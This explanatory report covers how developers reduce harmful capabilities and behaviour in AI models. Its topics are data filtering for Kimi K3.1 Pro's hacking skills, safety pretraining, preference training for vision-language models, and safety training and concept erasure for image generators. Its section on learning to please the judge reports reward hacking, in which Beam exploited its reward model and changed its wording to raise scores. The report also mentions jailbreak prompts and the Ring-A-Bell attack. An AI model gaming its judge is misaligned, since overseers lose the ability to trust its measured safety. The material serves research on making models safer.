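Facts about viruses appear in fairly few documents, but hacking skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it introduced in October 2026. It builds on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes as natively multimodal.

According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that its new model was getting steadily better at hacking during post-training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general data used partway through training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept the general coding tasks.

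Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The models had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and take control of the program. They received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the older K3 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

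Cutting the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the 57-point improvement over K3 seen without the cuts. The rest probably survived because exploiting a flaw depends on reading unfamiliar code, working out how it can go wrong, and testing the idea. Programmers need the same skills to fix bugs, so a developer that removed everything useful for hacking would be left with a poor programming model.

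Filtering might do more if a developer applied it from the start. Moonshot filtered the data only after the original pretraining, so the model could still draw on whatever K3 had already learned about security. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues supplied abstracts in their second set of questions, so it was a better measure of what the model could do with information than of how much it remembered.

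Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid releasing an open-weight model that was better at hacking than existing models, and it argued that defenders also benefit from open models that can find flaws. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers already had a slightly better model freely available.

The company had good reason to reduce the skill itself, because refusals had offered little protection in the previous model. According to NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

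### The case for keeping some harmful text

Some researchers argue that a model needs to learn about harmful material in order to recognise and avoid it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested alternatives to removing such material, using text-only models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then rewrote the risky passages.

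One original page showed a postcard of a lynching with almost no explanation. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Maini and colleagues turned the worst material into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons.

All the models then received ordinary safety training, after which they complied with fewer than 2% of harmful requests. Differences between the models appeared after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can weaken refusals even though the material is harmless.

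| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 23.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse, but rewriting and refusals made it considerably better. Maini and colleagues also inserted a special warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote an answer, a program repeatedly discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag. This lowered the success rate to 8.3%.

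The filter in this comparison removed everything with a score above 0, including mildly sensitive text, so the result doesn't show that removing only the most dangerous documents would backfire. The five-point increase is also small enough that chance differences between training runs could explain some of it.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models (2025)* reports a similar effect from adding toxic text to the pretraining data instead of removing it. Without later correction, the added text made the models' output more toxic. But a model trained with 10% toxic data responded better to prompting and to steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from patterns linked to toxic language. With light steering, this model was less toxic than all the alternatives the researchers compared, including one trained on clean data. They also found that toxic data made fine-tuning and training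 on preference data more effective.

These experiments measured different things from those in *Deep Ignorance*, which may be why the findings seem to conflict. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents, and works less well for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey a harmful request. A model can learn to insult someone without seeing a rare document. In their tests, filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, which fits this explanation.

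The distinction also weakens the argument that a model must know harmful content to recognise it. A model has to know that nerve agents are weapons to decline a request for one, but it doesn't need to know how to make them. The argument is stronger for hate speech, because a vision-language model that has never seen a hate symbol may describe it as a harmless decoration. Developers could keep or rewrite text that explains such symbols and still remove technical instructions.

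Another option is to give the knowledge to a separate safety classifier and keep it out of the main model. This works only for companies that keep their models on their own servers. Tagging harmful text has a weakness too, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the model still learns what the text contains and a jailbreak might draw it out.

### Dangerous knowledge in pictures

O'Brien and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work. If a developer builds a vision-language model on a filtered language model, it should still lack the filtered knowledge at first. But later training on images could restore that knowledge, since the images may include scanned papers, slides and labelled diagrams. Users could probably also supply the information by photographing a page, just as they could paste an abstract into a prompt.

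Image generators can now present technical information too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes the company's attempts to get its model to draw infographics that would help a novice make dangerous substances such as biological toxins. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI therefore set its safeguards as if the model were highly capable in biology, and wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images.

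OpenAI has not explained where the model got the information. It may have come from the training data, but the product also has a thinking mode that can search the web and plan a picture before drawing it. Filtering the training data would not stop the system from finding the facts online and putting them into a new diagram. OpenAI instead relies on its image monitor. It tested the monitor on 772 images in this risk category and found recall and precision similar to those of its biological-risk monitors for text.

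## How does feedback train models that answer questions about images?

Filtering limits what a vision-language model learns, while feedback-based training changes how it uses what it has learned. The feedback methods come from text-only chatbots and are harder to apply to images, because whoever judges an answer has to understand the picture as well as the words.

### From comparisons to training

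The developer gathers images and questions about them. One or more models write several answers to each question, and a person or a model compares the answers. Each comparison consists of a prompt x (the image and the question), a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b.

Suppose an image shows cleaning products on a shelf, and the user asks which ones to mix to make a poisonous gas. In answer A, the model declines and explains how to store the bottles safely. In answer B, it names two bottles and gives instructions. A labeller judging safety will prefer answer A.

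The developer can use such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer y a score, r(x, y). It is usually a copy of an existing model with a new final layer that outputs a number instead of words. For each comparison, training tries to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, in this case the reward model's estimated probability that a labeller would prefer a to b. If an untrained reward model scores a at 0.5 and b at 1.5, the estimate is 27% and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the scores to 2 and 0, the estimate rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

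The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged. A reward model trained this way can rank answers, but its scores don't show whether either answer is acceptable. If both answers help the poisoner, one is still ranked above the other.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The vision-language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because strange text sometimes scores well.

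Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. Its loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x))])

The symbol π(a|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer a to prompt x, and π₀(a|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of that model from before training. Each ratio therefore measures how much more likely an answer has become. The developer chooses β.

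In the example, both ratios start at 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes a four times as likely and b a quarter as likely. The bracket becomes log 4 − log ¼, or 2.77. With β = 0.1 the loss is still 0.56, and moving the model further can reduce it a lot. With β = 1 the loss is only 0.06, so there is little left to reduce. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from its starting point.

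DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but its loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. For example, the loss falls if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected answer becomes one thirty-second as likely. The model would then give other answers more often, and no labeller has judged those. A common remedy is to also train the model to reproduce the preferred answers.

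### Earlier work on invented details

Much of the early feedback training for vision-language models was meant to stop them from inventing details, such as a dog that isn't in the photograph. For RLHF-V (2024), people corrected the errors in a model's answers, and the model was then trained on those corrections with a variant of DPO. RLAIF-V, a later project, got its feedback from open models that checked each claim in an answer against the image. LLaVA-RLHF gave its reward model extra facts about each image to make it less likely to reward confident but false descriptions.

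These techniques carried over to safety, but the improved behaviour did not reliably carry over. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied RLHF-V to LLaVA-1.5-7B and used GPT-4o to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on five sets of test questions. The trained model's safety win rate, where 50% would mean no change, was 56% and 69% on two sets but between 31% and 46% on the other three. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it was below 50% on all five.

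Ji and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the result isn't surprising. A model that describes a photograph more accurately isn't necessarily more likely to decline a harmful request about it, and might even give a more accurate harmful answer.

### One label or two?

Labellers who give a single mark have to weigh helpfulness against safety. In the cleaning-products example, the answer with instructions is more helpful in the narrow sense that it gives the user what they asked for. One labeller might choose it for that reason while another rejects it as dangerous, and the training data would not show why they differed.

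Ji and colleagues collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety on the same pairs of answers, then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on each set of labels separately. On their own test questions, training on the safety labels made the model much safer, with a safety win rate of 79.3%, while training on the helpfulness labels made it much less safe, with a safety win rate of 23.5%.

A single mark can still work if the judge considers both helpfulness and harmlessness. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a fully automatic process to build a preference dataset of 100,788 samples covering 53 kinds of harm. Each sample has an image, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected one. According to the paper, models trained on the dataset became more harmless and more helpful, and kept their core abilities. But a developer who later wants a different balance between the two qualities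 has to label the pairs again, because a single mark doesn't record them separately.

### Safe RLHF-V's dataset

One of Ji and colleagues' criticisms of SPA-VL is that its images often add little to the danger. When they gave Qwen2-VL-7B the questions from SPA-VL, the share of unsafe answers rose from 4.0% without the images to 10.8% with them. For their own dataset, BeaverTails-V, it rose from 3.6% to 27.6%. But with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the images added nearly as much for SPA-VL (18.8 percentage points) as for BeaverTails-V (21.6). How much an image contributes therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset.

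To build BeaverTails-V, the team searched the web for images in 20 categories of harm and filtered them by hand. A vision-language model wrote eight questions for each image, some using jailbreak techniques. For each of 32,000 questions, the team picked one of several models' answers at random and paired it with the answer that differed most from it in meaning. They also added some refusals from a model that refuses concisely, because the other models rarely refused.

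The safety scale runs from −3 to 3. Harmful answers score below zero, a bare refusal scores 0 or 1, and an answer that also warns the user or offers responsible advice scores 2 or 3. The scale therefore somewhat favors answers that do more than refuse.

Much of the feedback may come from a model, even though the method's name refers to human feedback. The paper introduces its labelling of answers by citing earlier work in which GPT-4o was as accurate as human annotators, which suggests that GPT-4o did at least some of the labelling.

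### The reward, the cost and the multiplier

Safe RLHF-V trains two scoring models. The reward model learns from the helpfulness marks, using the loss given earlier. The cost model learns from the safety marks, and a higher cost means a more harmful answer. For the cleaning-products example, where a is safe and b is harmful, its loss is:

loss = −log σ(C(x, b) − C(x, a)) − k × [log σ(C(x, b)) + log σ(−C(x, a))]

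C is the cost, and k sets the weight of the second part. The first part pushes the harmful answer's cost above the safe one's. The second part pushes the harmful answer's cost above zero and the safe answer's below zero. If both answers were harmful, it would push both costs above zero. The cost model therefore learns the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which an ordinary reward model can't.

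The aim is to make the average reward as high as possible while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't enforce such a rule directly, so Ji and colleagues turn it into a penalty. Training tries to minimise

−(average reward) + λ × (average cost)

where λ, the multiplier, sets how heavily harm counts. After each round, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← λ + α × (average cost − d)

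Here d is the permitted cost and α controls the step size. If α is 0.1, d is 0 and the average cost is 2, λ rises by 0.2. When the average cost is below d, λ falls. The algorithm also rescales the two goals, giving helpfulness a weight of 1 / (1 + λ) and safety a weight of λ / (1 + λ), so safety has no weight when λ is 0 and four fifths of the weight when λ is 4.

The algorithm keeps the multiplier λ between zero and a fixed maximum, because it could otherwise grow large enough to make the model collapse. In the training run the paper describes, λ quickly hit the maximum and stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer. It then rose and fell with the reward and the cost, and finally sank to zero. When the team instead fixed λ in advance, the results depended heavily on the value they picked, and extreme values produced gibberish. With an adjustable λ, Qwen2-VL-7B reached win rates of about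 70% on both measures, whatever the starting value.

The penalty is weaker than the rule it replaces because it depends on the average cost, while the rule covers every answer. For example, nine very safe answers with a cost of −3 each and one very unsafe answer with a cost of 10 average −1.7, which would satisfy a limit of zero. A developer who worries mainly about rare, severe harms would need to monitor the worst answers separately.

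### How well Safe RLHF-V worked

The table shows win rates against the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by GPT-4o. The last column is for the simpler method, DPO on the safety marks alone.

| Test questions | Safe RLHF-V, helpfulness | Safe RLHF-V, safety | DPO on safety marks, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 77.0% | 57.9% | 79.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 77.4% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
| SPA-VL | 61.3% | 62.0% | 76.2% |
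| VLGuard | 79.3% | 85.2% | 91.0% |
| VLSBench | 81.4% | 61.1% | 66.7% |

Safe RLHF-V improved both safety and helpfulness on every set, and it did the same for Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. DPO would have been better for a developer who cared only about safety, at least on this model. Most companies want a safer model without giving up helpfulness, and Safe RLHF-V is useful to them.

Ji and colleagues summarise the gains as 34.2% for safety and 34.3% for helpfulness. The helpfulness figure matches LLaVA-1.6-7B's average win rate of 67%, which is 34% higher than 50%. So GPT-4o preferred the new model's answers about two times in three. That is a real improvement, but win rates don't measure how many of the winning answers were still harmful, so the gains don't mean that harmful answers fell by a third.

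Safety was also harder than helpfulness to learn from comparisons. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model picked the more helpful answer 82.2% of the time, while the cost model picked the safer one only 54.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 comparisons, the figures rose to 86.3% and 80.4%.

### MM-RLHF and written critiques

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) relied much more heavily on people in *MM-RLHF*. The researchers started with 10 million samples and selected about 30,000 varied questions about images and video, including 2,000 about safety. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several large open models wrote the answers.

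More than 50 annotators then spent two months scoring the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. They also ranked the answers and explained their rankings. If all the answers were equally poor, an annotator wrote a correct one as the winner, and if all were equally good, the annotator added deliberate mistakes to one to make a loser. This process produced over 120,000 comparisons.

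Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model to write a critique of each answer and then use the critique to score the answer. An ordinary reward model would learn only from the rankings, not the explanations. The annotators' explanations were accurate but too brief to train the model well, so GPT-4o expanded them, under instructions not to add new claims.

The team tested several versions on 170 comparisons that people had labelled:

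| Judge | Correct on all pairs | Correct on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 72% |
| Reward model that only scores | 75% | 69% |
| Reward model trained on the brief explanations | 79% | 69% |
| Reward model trained on the expanded explanations | 85% | 66% |
| The same model, given the annotators' explanations | 93% | 69% |

Writing critiques helped a great deal overall but did nothing for safety. Even when given the annotators' own explanations, the model chose the safer answer only 69% of the time. The safety figures are based on a few dozen pairs at most, so the small differences between rows are not meaningful. But the gap between safety and everything else is large, and Ji and colleagues' cost model had similar trouble. One possible reason is that an explanation such as "misreads the number on the sign" settles which answer is better, but with "too much detail about the weapon"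 the model must still judge how much detail is too much.

Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models with a version of DPO in which clear-cut comparisons count for more. If δ is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers, they replace the fixed β with

β₀ × (1 + w × (1 − e^(−kδ)))

where β₀ is the starting value, and w and k control how far and how fast β rises. With β₀ = 0.1 and both w and k at 0.5, a gap of 0.2 gives a β of 0.105 and a gap of 4 gives 0.143. People still decide which answer wins. A mistaken reward model can therefore give a safety comparison too little or too much weight, but it can't reverse the result.

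The largest of the three models, LLaVA-OV-7B, improved the most. Its average rate of unsafe behaviour across the safety tests fell from 40.2% to 13.9%. The rate fell from 65.4% to 47.1% for one of the smaller models and from 46.6% to 38.9% for the other. The paper's text describes a reduction of at least 50%, but its results show a reduction that large only for LLaVA-OV-7B.

The training also worked less well against harmful pictures than against harmful text. In tests with sexual or otherwise explicit material, the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-OV-7B through the text fell from 60.4% to 10.6% after training, while the rate for attacks through the image fell from 80.1% to 24.2%.

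### Beam's separate safety teacher

Safe RLHF-V balances helpfulness and safety within a single training run. The AI company Reflection instead trained separate models and then combined them into its open-weight model, Beam.

Beam appears to be a text-only model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on web text, code and scientific documents, and an architecture with no image encoder. Reflection also left the 172 questions with pictures out of Beam's virology test. Reflection's approach could be applied to a vision-language model, but its results only provide evidence about text.

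Reflection trained two models: an agentic teacher for coding, mathematics and long tasks, and an alignment teacher for safety, accuracy and conversation. The alignment teacher first learned from written examples. To make the safety examples, Reflection gave a model its safety policy and a request, and the model wrote several answers with its reasoning. A judge threw out answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer sounded like a recital of the policy. The teacher trained on the results without seeing the policy, so it had to learn the principles rather than look them up.

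Reflection then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A judge rewarded the model for answering harmless requests and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones. For jailbreaks, Reflection also showed the judge the plain request that the attacker had disguised. This made the judge more accurate, for much the same reason that extra facts about an image helped LLaVA-RLHF's reward model.

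Finally, Reflection merged the two teachers into one student through distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's probabilities. The student writes an answer itself. At every step, the system compares the probabilities that the student gives to all possible next words, p, with those of the teacher, q, and tries to reduce the difference:

difference = sum of p × log(p / q) over all possible next words

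Suppose the only possible responses to a harmful request were "Sorry" and "Sure". If the student gives each a probability of 50% and the teacher gives "Sorry" 90%, the difference is 0.51. It reaches zero when the student also gives "Sorry" 90%. The alignment teacher supervised all the safety tasks, the agentic teacher supervised coding and mathematics, and they shared tasks such as following complicated instructions.

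Each stage shifted the balance between refusing too little and refusing too much. Relative to the alignment teacher's rates after the written examples, reinforcement learning raised its rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests by 8.3% but lowered its rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging then lowered the rate for harmful requests by 4.4% and raised the rate for harmless ones by 9.9%. Together, the two stages made Beam slightly better at turning down harmful requests and left its handling of harmless ones nearly unchanged.

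In Reflection's conversational tests, the finished Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. In an earlier trial, increasing the teacher's size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data, nearly halved refusals of harmless requests but made the model slightly worse at handling harmful ones.

A merged model might also switch between its teachers' habits depending on what a prompt looks like. Reflection tested this by placing hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversation. The model still reasoned well, but it sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before it behaved like the alignment teacher. Reflection did not test the more worrying case of a harmful request inside a coding task. For a vision-language model, the equivalent might be a harmful request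 inside a screenshot of code.

### Human labels and AI feedback

AI feedback is attractive mainly because it is faster than human annotation. MM-RLHF's annotators needed more than eight minutes on average for an image question with a long answer. At that speed, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to annotate as many samples as SPA-VL contains. A model can do this in days and repeat it whenever the policy changes.

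Annotators also disagree with each other, especially about images. Ji and colleagues found that annotators paid attention to different parts of a picture and so disagreed about whether an answer was safe. They added grades of severity partly to reduce this problem. For Beam, Reflection had five people label each pair and averaged the labels of the three who agreed most. It then tuned a model judge on these labels, and the judge agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other. That judge assessed ordinary text conversations, though, and MM-RLHF's results suggest that safety questions about images are harder.

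The disadvantage of AI feedback is that the trained model inherits the judge's mistakes. Suppose people mislabel a fifth of the pictures that contain written instructions, roughly at random. The reward model still gets four correct labels for every wrong one, so it can learn the right rule. But if a model judge mislabels a fifth of them because it can't read handwriting, the reward model may learn that handwritten instructions are always harmless. More labels from the same judge would only reinforce the error.

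Zhang and colleagues argue for human labels in their MM-RLHF paper, pointing out that GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators on about a quarter of the test comparisons. The paper doesn't report how often two annotators disagreed with each other, so some of that disagreement may be ordinary variation between human judges. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and current models are probably better judges.

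The team also had LLaVA-OV-7B write its own answers, ranked them with various reward models, and trained it on the rankings. Better reward models gave slightly better results, but training on the human comparisons worked far better. The answers in the human comparisons came from much stronger models, so the difference may not be due to the human labels alone. Sometimes all eight of a small model's answers to a question were wrong, which left even a perfect reward model with no correct answer to choose.

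A sensible compromise is to use people where models are weakest and models for the rest. Reflection took roughly this approach, collecting new human labels on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks and using them to correct the model judges that did most of the scoring.

### Learning to please the judge

Training increases whatever behaviour the judge rewards, whether or not the developer wanted it, so a model's score can rise without the model becoming safer. If a judge gives too much credit for warnings, a model may learn to begin with a stern warning and then provide the dangerous instructions anyway. If a judge checks the text carefully but the picture only superficially, training does little to teach the model to recognise danger in pictures.

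Reflection used a simple formula to predict which habits would spread during reinforcement learning. If p is the share of answers that show a habit, the speed at which its log-odds grow is roughly

2 × c × g × p × (1 − p)

where g measures how much better the judge scores answers with the habit than answers without it, and c depends on the training set-up. A habit that the judge slightly favours grows slowly while it is rare, then speeds up. At the same g, the log-odds grow about 13 times as fast when half of the answers show the habit as when 2% do. A developer who checks only the early stages of training could easily miss it.

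Reflection ran into several problems with the rewards used to train Beam. In the first version of helpfulness training, Beam's ratings on separate test conversations peaked early and then collapsed as it learned to exploit its reward model. The reward model also favored longer answers, so Reflection added a length penalty. In training on factual questions, the judge at first gave different credit for confident and hedged answers, and Beam learned to raise its score by changing its wording. Reflection replaced this with a simpler scale of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for admitting ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer.

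For vision-language models, the evidence from *Safe RLHF-V* and *MM-RLHF* is less direct. In *Safe RLHF-V*, GPT-4o judged the final answers and probably also supplied some of the training labels, so some of the measured improvement could come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly. Ji and colleagues used several sets of test questions, which guards against a model that has learned only one kind of question, but GPT-4o was the judge for all of them.

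In MM-RLHF, training raised LLaVA-OV-7B's refusal rate on one set of multimodal jailbreaks from 62.0% to 88.3%, but its score for identifying risks fell from 82.0% to 76.0%. The model may have learned to refuse without getting better at spotting danger. However, the risk score rose for the two smaller models, so the drop may be specific to one training run.

The MM-RLHF team also found that LLaVA-Critic, an existing judge for vision-language models, chose the answer that people preferred in at most 45% of their test comparisons. They think it was trained too narrowly on conversations and everyday photographs. A developer who used such a judge to train a model on unfamiliar material would often reward the wrong answer.

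The most direct check is to have people label new answers from the trained model. Old labels are of limited use because they cover answers the model gave before it learned to exploit the judge. Reflection calls fresh human judgements its main defence against this problem. Its model judge predicted that people would prefer the finished Beam's answers to those of a rival model, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred them 56.3% of the time. This suggests that the judge was reliable on ordinary conversation. A developer of a vision-language model would need to run the same check on harmful requests with images, where the judges in MM-RLHF's tests were much less reliable.

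## How does feedback train image and video generators?

A vision-language model can refuse a harmful request in words, but an image generator can only produce images, so its developer has to decide what it should draw when a user asks for, say, a picture of a stabbing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, tested three replacements when training Stable Diffusion 1.5: a black image, the harmful image with a warning sign over it, and a harmless version of the same scene. On their test prompts, the model produced unsafe images 21% of the time after training with black images, 16% with warning signs and 7% with harmless scenes. Training with black images also damaged ordinary pictures the most. The harmless version probably works best because it differs from the harmful image mainly in the part that has to change.

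DPO compares the probabilities of two answers, so it needs a substitute for those probabilities when it trains a diffusion model. A language model writes one word at a time, and a developer can find the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words. A diffusion model instead generates an image by removing noise over perhaps 50 steps. Many sequences of steps can produce the same image, and adding up their probabilities is impractical.

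### Preference training over many steps

Diffusion-DPO, a method from 2023, uses the model's denoising error as the substitute. The training program adds noise to a picture, the model predicts that noise, and the error E measures how far off the prediction is. A low error means that the model is good at restoring such a picture, and therefore more likely to produce one like it. For a prompt with a preferred picture a and a rejected picture b, the loss is:

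loss = −log σ(−β × [(E(a) − E₀(a)) − (E(b) − E₀(b))])

E₀ is the error of a frozen copy of the model from before training. Suppose the errors on a and b both start at 0.20, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training lowers the error on a to 0.18 and raises the error on b to 0.25, the term in brackets is −0.07, and with β = 20 the loss falls to 0.22. The program adds a different amount of noise each time, so the model learns the preference at every stage of denoising. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes this as spreading the objective over the whole path from noise to picture.

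As with text, the loss can fall even while the model gets worse at both pictures, so careless training can damage image quality.

The developers of Diffusion-DPO trained the image generator SDXL on more than 851,000 human comparisons, according to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025). A version trained on AI feedback did about as well. But the human comparisons recorded which picture people liked, so a developer who wants a safer model needs comparisons about safety.

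### AlignGuard's pairs of pictures

AlignGuard, first released as SafetyDPO, creates such comparisons automatically. Liu and colleagues started with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories. A language model wrote harmful prompts about them, then rewrote each prompt without the harmful part, producing 23,690 pairs of prompts. The image generator then generated an image for each prompt.

The team then used Diffusion-DPO to train the model to prefer the safe picture in each pair, for both the harmful prompt and the safe one. Training on the harmful prompts taught the model to ignore the harmful part of a request, while training on the safe prompts helped it keep following harmless requests. Without training on the safe prompts, the unsafe output rate was 16% instead of 7%, and ordinary pictures were worse.

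The method uses no human labels and assumes that the image from the harmful prompt is always the worse one in each pair. However, two classifiers flagged only about half of the images the original model generated from such prompts. Many training pairs therefore probably contained two harmless images, which would teach the model little about safety.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each category of harm. They then merged the adapters based on which one responded most strongly and most often at each point in the network. The merged adapter's unsafe output rate was between 4% and 9% in every category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single adapter trained on all the data.

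The table shows results before and after training. I2P is a set of 4,703 prompts, written by people, that tend to produce inappropriate images. FID, or Fréchet inception distance, measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. Lower scores are better, but scores from different studies aren't comparable.

| Model | Unsafe output, AlignGuard's test prompts | Unsafe output, I2P | FID, harmless prompts |
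|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 7% | 36% → 11% | 69.8 → 71.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 12% | 35% → 12% | 70.5 → 72.0 |
| SDXL | 49% → 9% | 31% → 8% | 68.9 → 75.2 |

The improvement is large, and it carried over to prompts unlike those in training. Image quality fell slightly for the two older models and more noticeably for SDXL. The results may vary a lot between training runs. The unsafe output rate was 10% with a tenth of the training data, 17% with half, and 7% with all of it. This pattern is too uneven to support Liu and colleagues' interpretation that more data helps.

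### A safety score as the reward

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score finished pictures, but not paired examples. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed how to apply it to image generators by treating each denoising step as one decision in a series. The algorithm then makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. One difficulty is that only the finished picture is scored, so the score doesn't identify which steps made it unsafe.

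*ShieldDiff* (Han, Mohamed and Li, 2024) used this approach to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Part of the reward came from NudeNet, a nudity detector, with different weights for different body parts. The rest came from a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Without the CLIP score, the model lost some image quality and followed prompts less closely.

*ShieldDiff* reports that NudeNet found no nudity in 97.8% of the trained model's images for 931 sexual prompts, compared with 83.3% for SafeGen, an earlier method. On harmless captions, it reports that FID worsened from 19.6 to 24.6, while the CLIP score barely changed. But NudeNet was used both to train the model and to evaluate it, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what NudeNet detects. The comparison also has no figure for the original model, so it doesn't show how much nudity the training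 removed.

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, used one detector for training and another for testing, which makes its evidence stronger. It also changed how the reward protects harmless content. A captioning model describes each picture, a filter deletes words such as "nude", and the reward depends on how well the picture matches the cleaned caption. For example, "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair", so the model can remove the nudity without removing the woman. On I2P, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 810 to 38, while FID rose from 19.6 to 26.7.

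A poorly designed reward can badly degrade a model's images. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that penalised pictures for matching harmful prompts. This nearly eliminated nudity, but FID (lower is better) rose from 91 to 167, presumably because a broken picture also fails to match the prompt. The paper's own method averages the CLIP encodings of safe descriptions and of unsafe ones, then uses the difference between the two averages as a "safe direction". When a prompt is harmful, the method shifts its encoding in that direction and rewards pictures that match the shifted version. In the same test, this removed even more nudity and raised FID only to 99.

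For each prompt, the model generates several images, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Without this comparison, harmful prompts tend to produce larger and more variable rewards than harmless ones, which could make the training overcorrect.

The main version of SafeDiffusion-R1 cut detections of exposed body parts on I2P from 646 to 31, and the share of inappropriate images of all kinds from 48.9% to 18.1%. A variant trained only on unsafe descriptions cut detections to 15 but left 33.4% of images inappropriate. The abstract reports the 15 detections and the 18.1% share together, although neither version achieved both. FID also rose from 37 to 52. Kumar, Deria and colleagues blame this mainly on training with synthetic images and argue that the pictures still look good.

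All of these experiments used still images, and Han and colleagues left video for future work. Many video generators also remove noise in steps, so the same training could work on them. But the judge would have to check many frames per clip, and some harms are visible only in the movement between frames.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure edits a trained model so that it stops drawing a named thing, such as nudity, guns or Van Gogh's style. In the simplest form, the developer supplies only a word. With ESD, a widely used method, the original model makes two predictions about the same noisy picture, one with the word and one without it. The difference between them shows how the word changes the prediction. ESD then fine-tunes a copy of the model to shift its prediction in the opposite direction whenever it receives the word. Other methods calculate new values for some of the weights directly,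 without training.

Han and Li compared their own erasure method with several others on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detections in this table come from the 4,703 I2P prompts and include feet, bellies and armpits. The Ring-A-Bell attack searches for prompts that bring back an erased concept.

| Method | Exposed body parts detected | FID | Images without nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Images without nudity, starting from a nude picture |
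|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 810 | 19.6 | 0% | not tested |
| ESD | 133 | 23.6 | 63.5% | 12.4% |
| MACE | 117 | 24.0 | 73.1% | 8.4% |
| RECE | 92 | 22.1 | 95.4% | 28.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 53 | 27.0 | 73.3% | 9.8% |
| ForceForget | 38 | 26.7 | 100% | 96.4% |

Erasure works fairly well against ordinary prompts, though it moderately worsens FID. The results in the last column are more worrying. When the model received a nude picture along with the prompt "a photo of a naked person", the older methods nearly always failed. They had changed how the model responds to words, but here much of the nudity came from the picture.

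Concept erasure also makes models worse at harmless requests. In tests by Kumar, Deria and colleagues, RECE reduced the model's success at drawing two requested objects together from 39.7% to 27.0%. Han and Li found that models treated with MACE or Co-Erasing could no longer draw recognisable celebrities. They count this as a loss, though a company worried about fake nude pictures of real people might welcome it.

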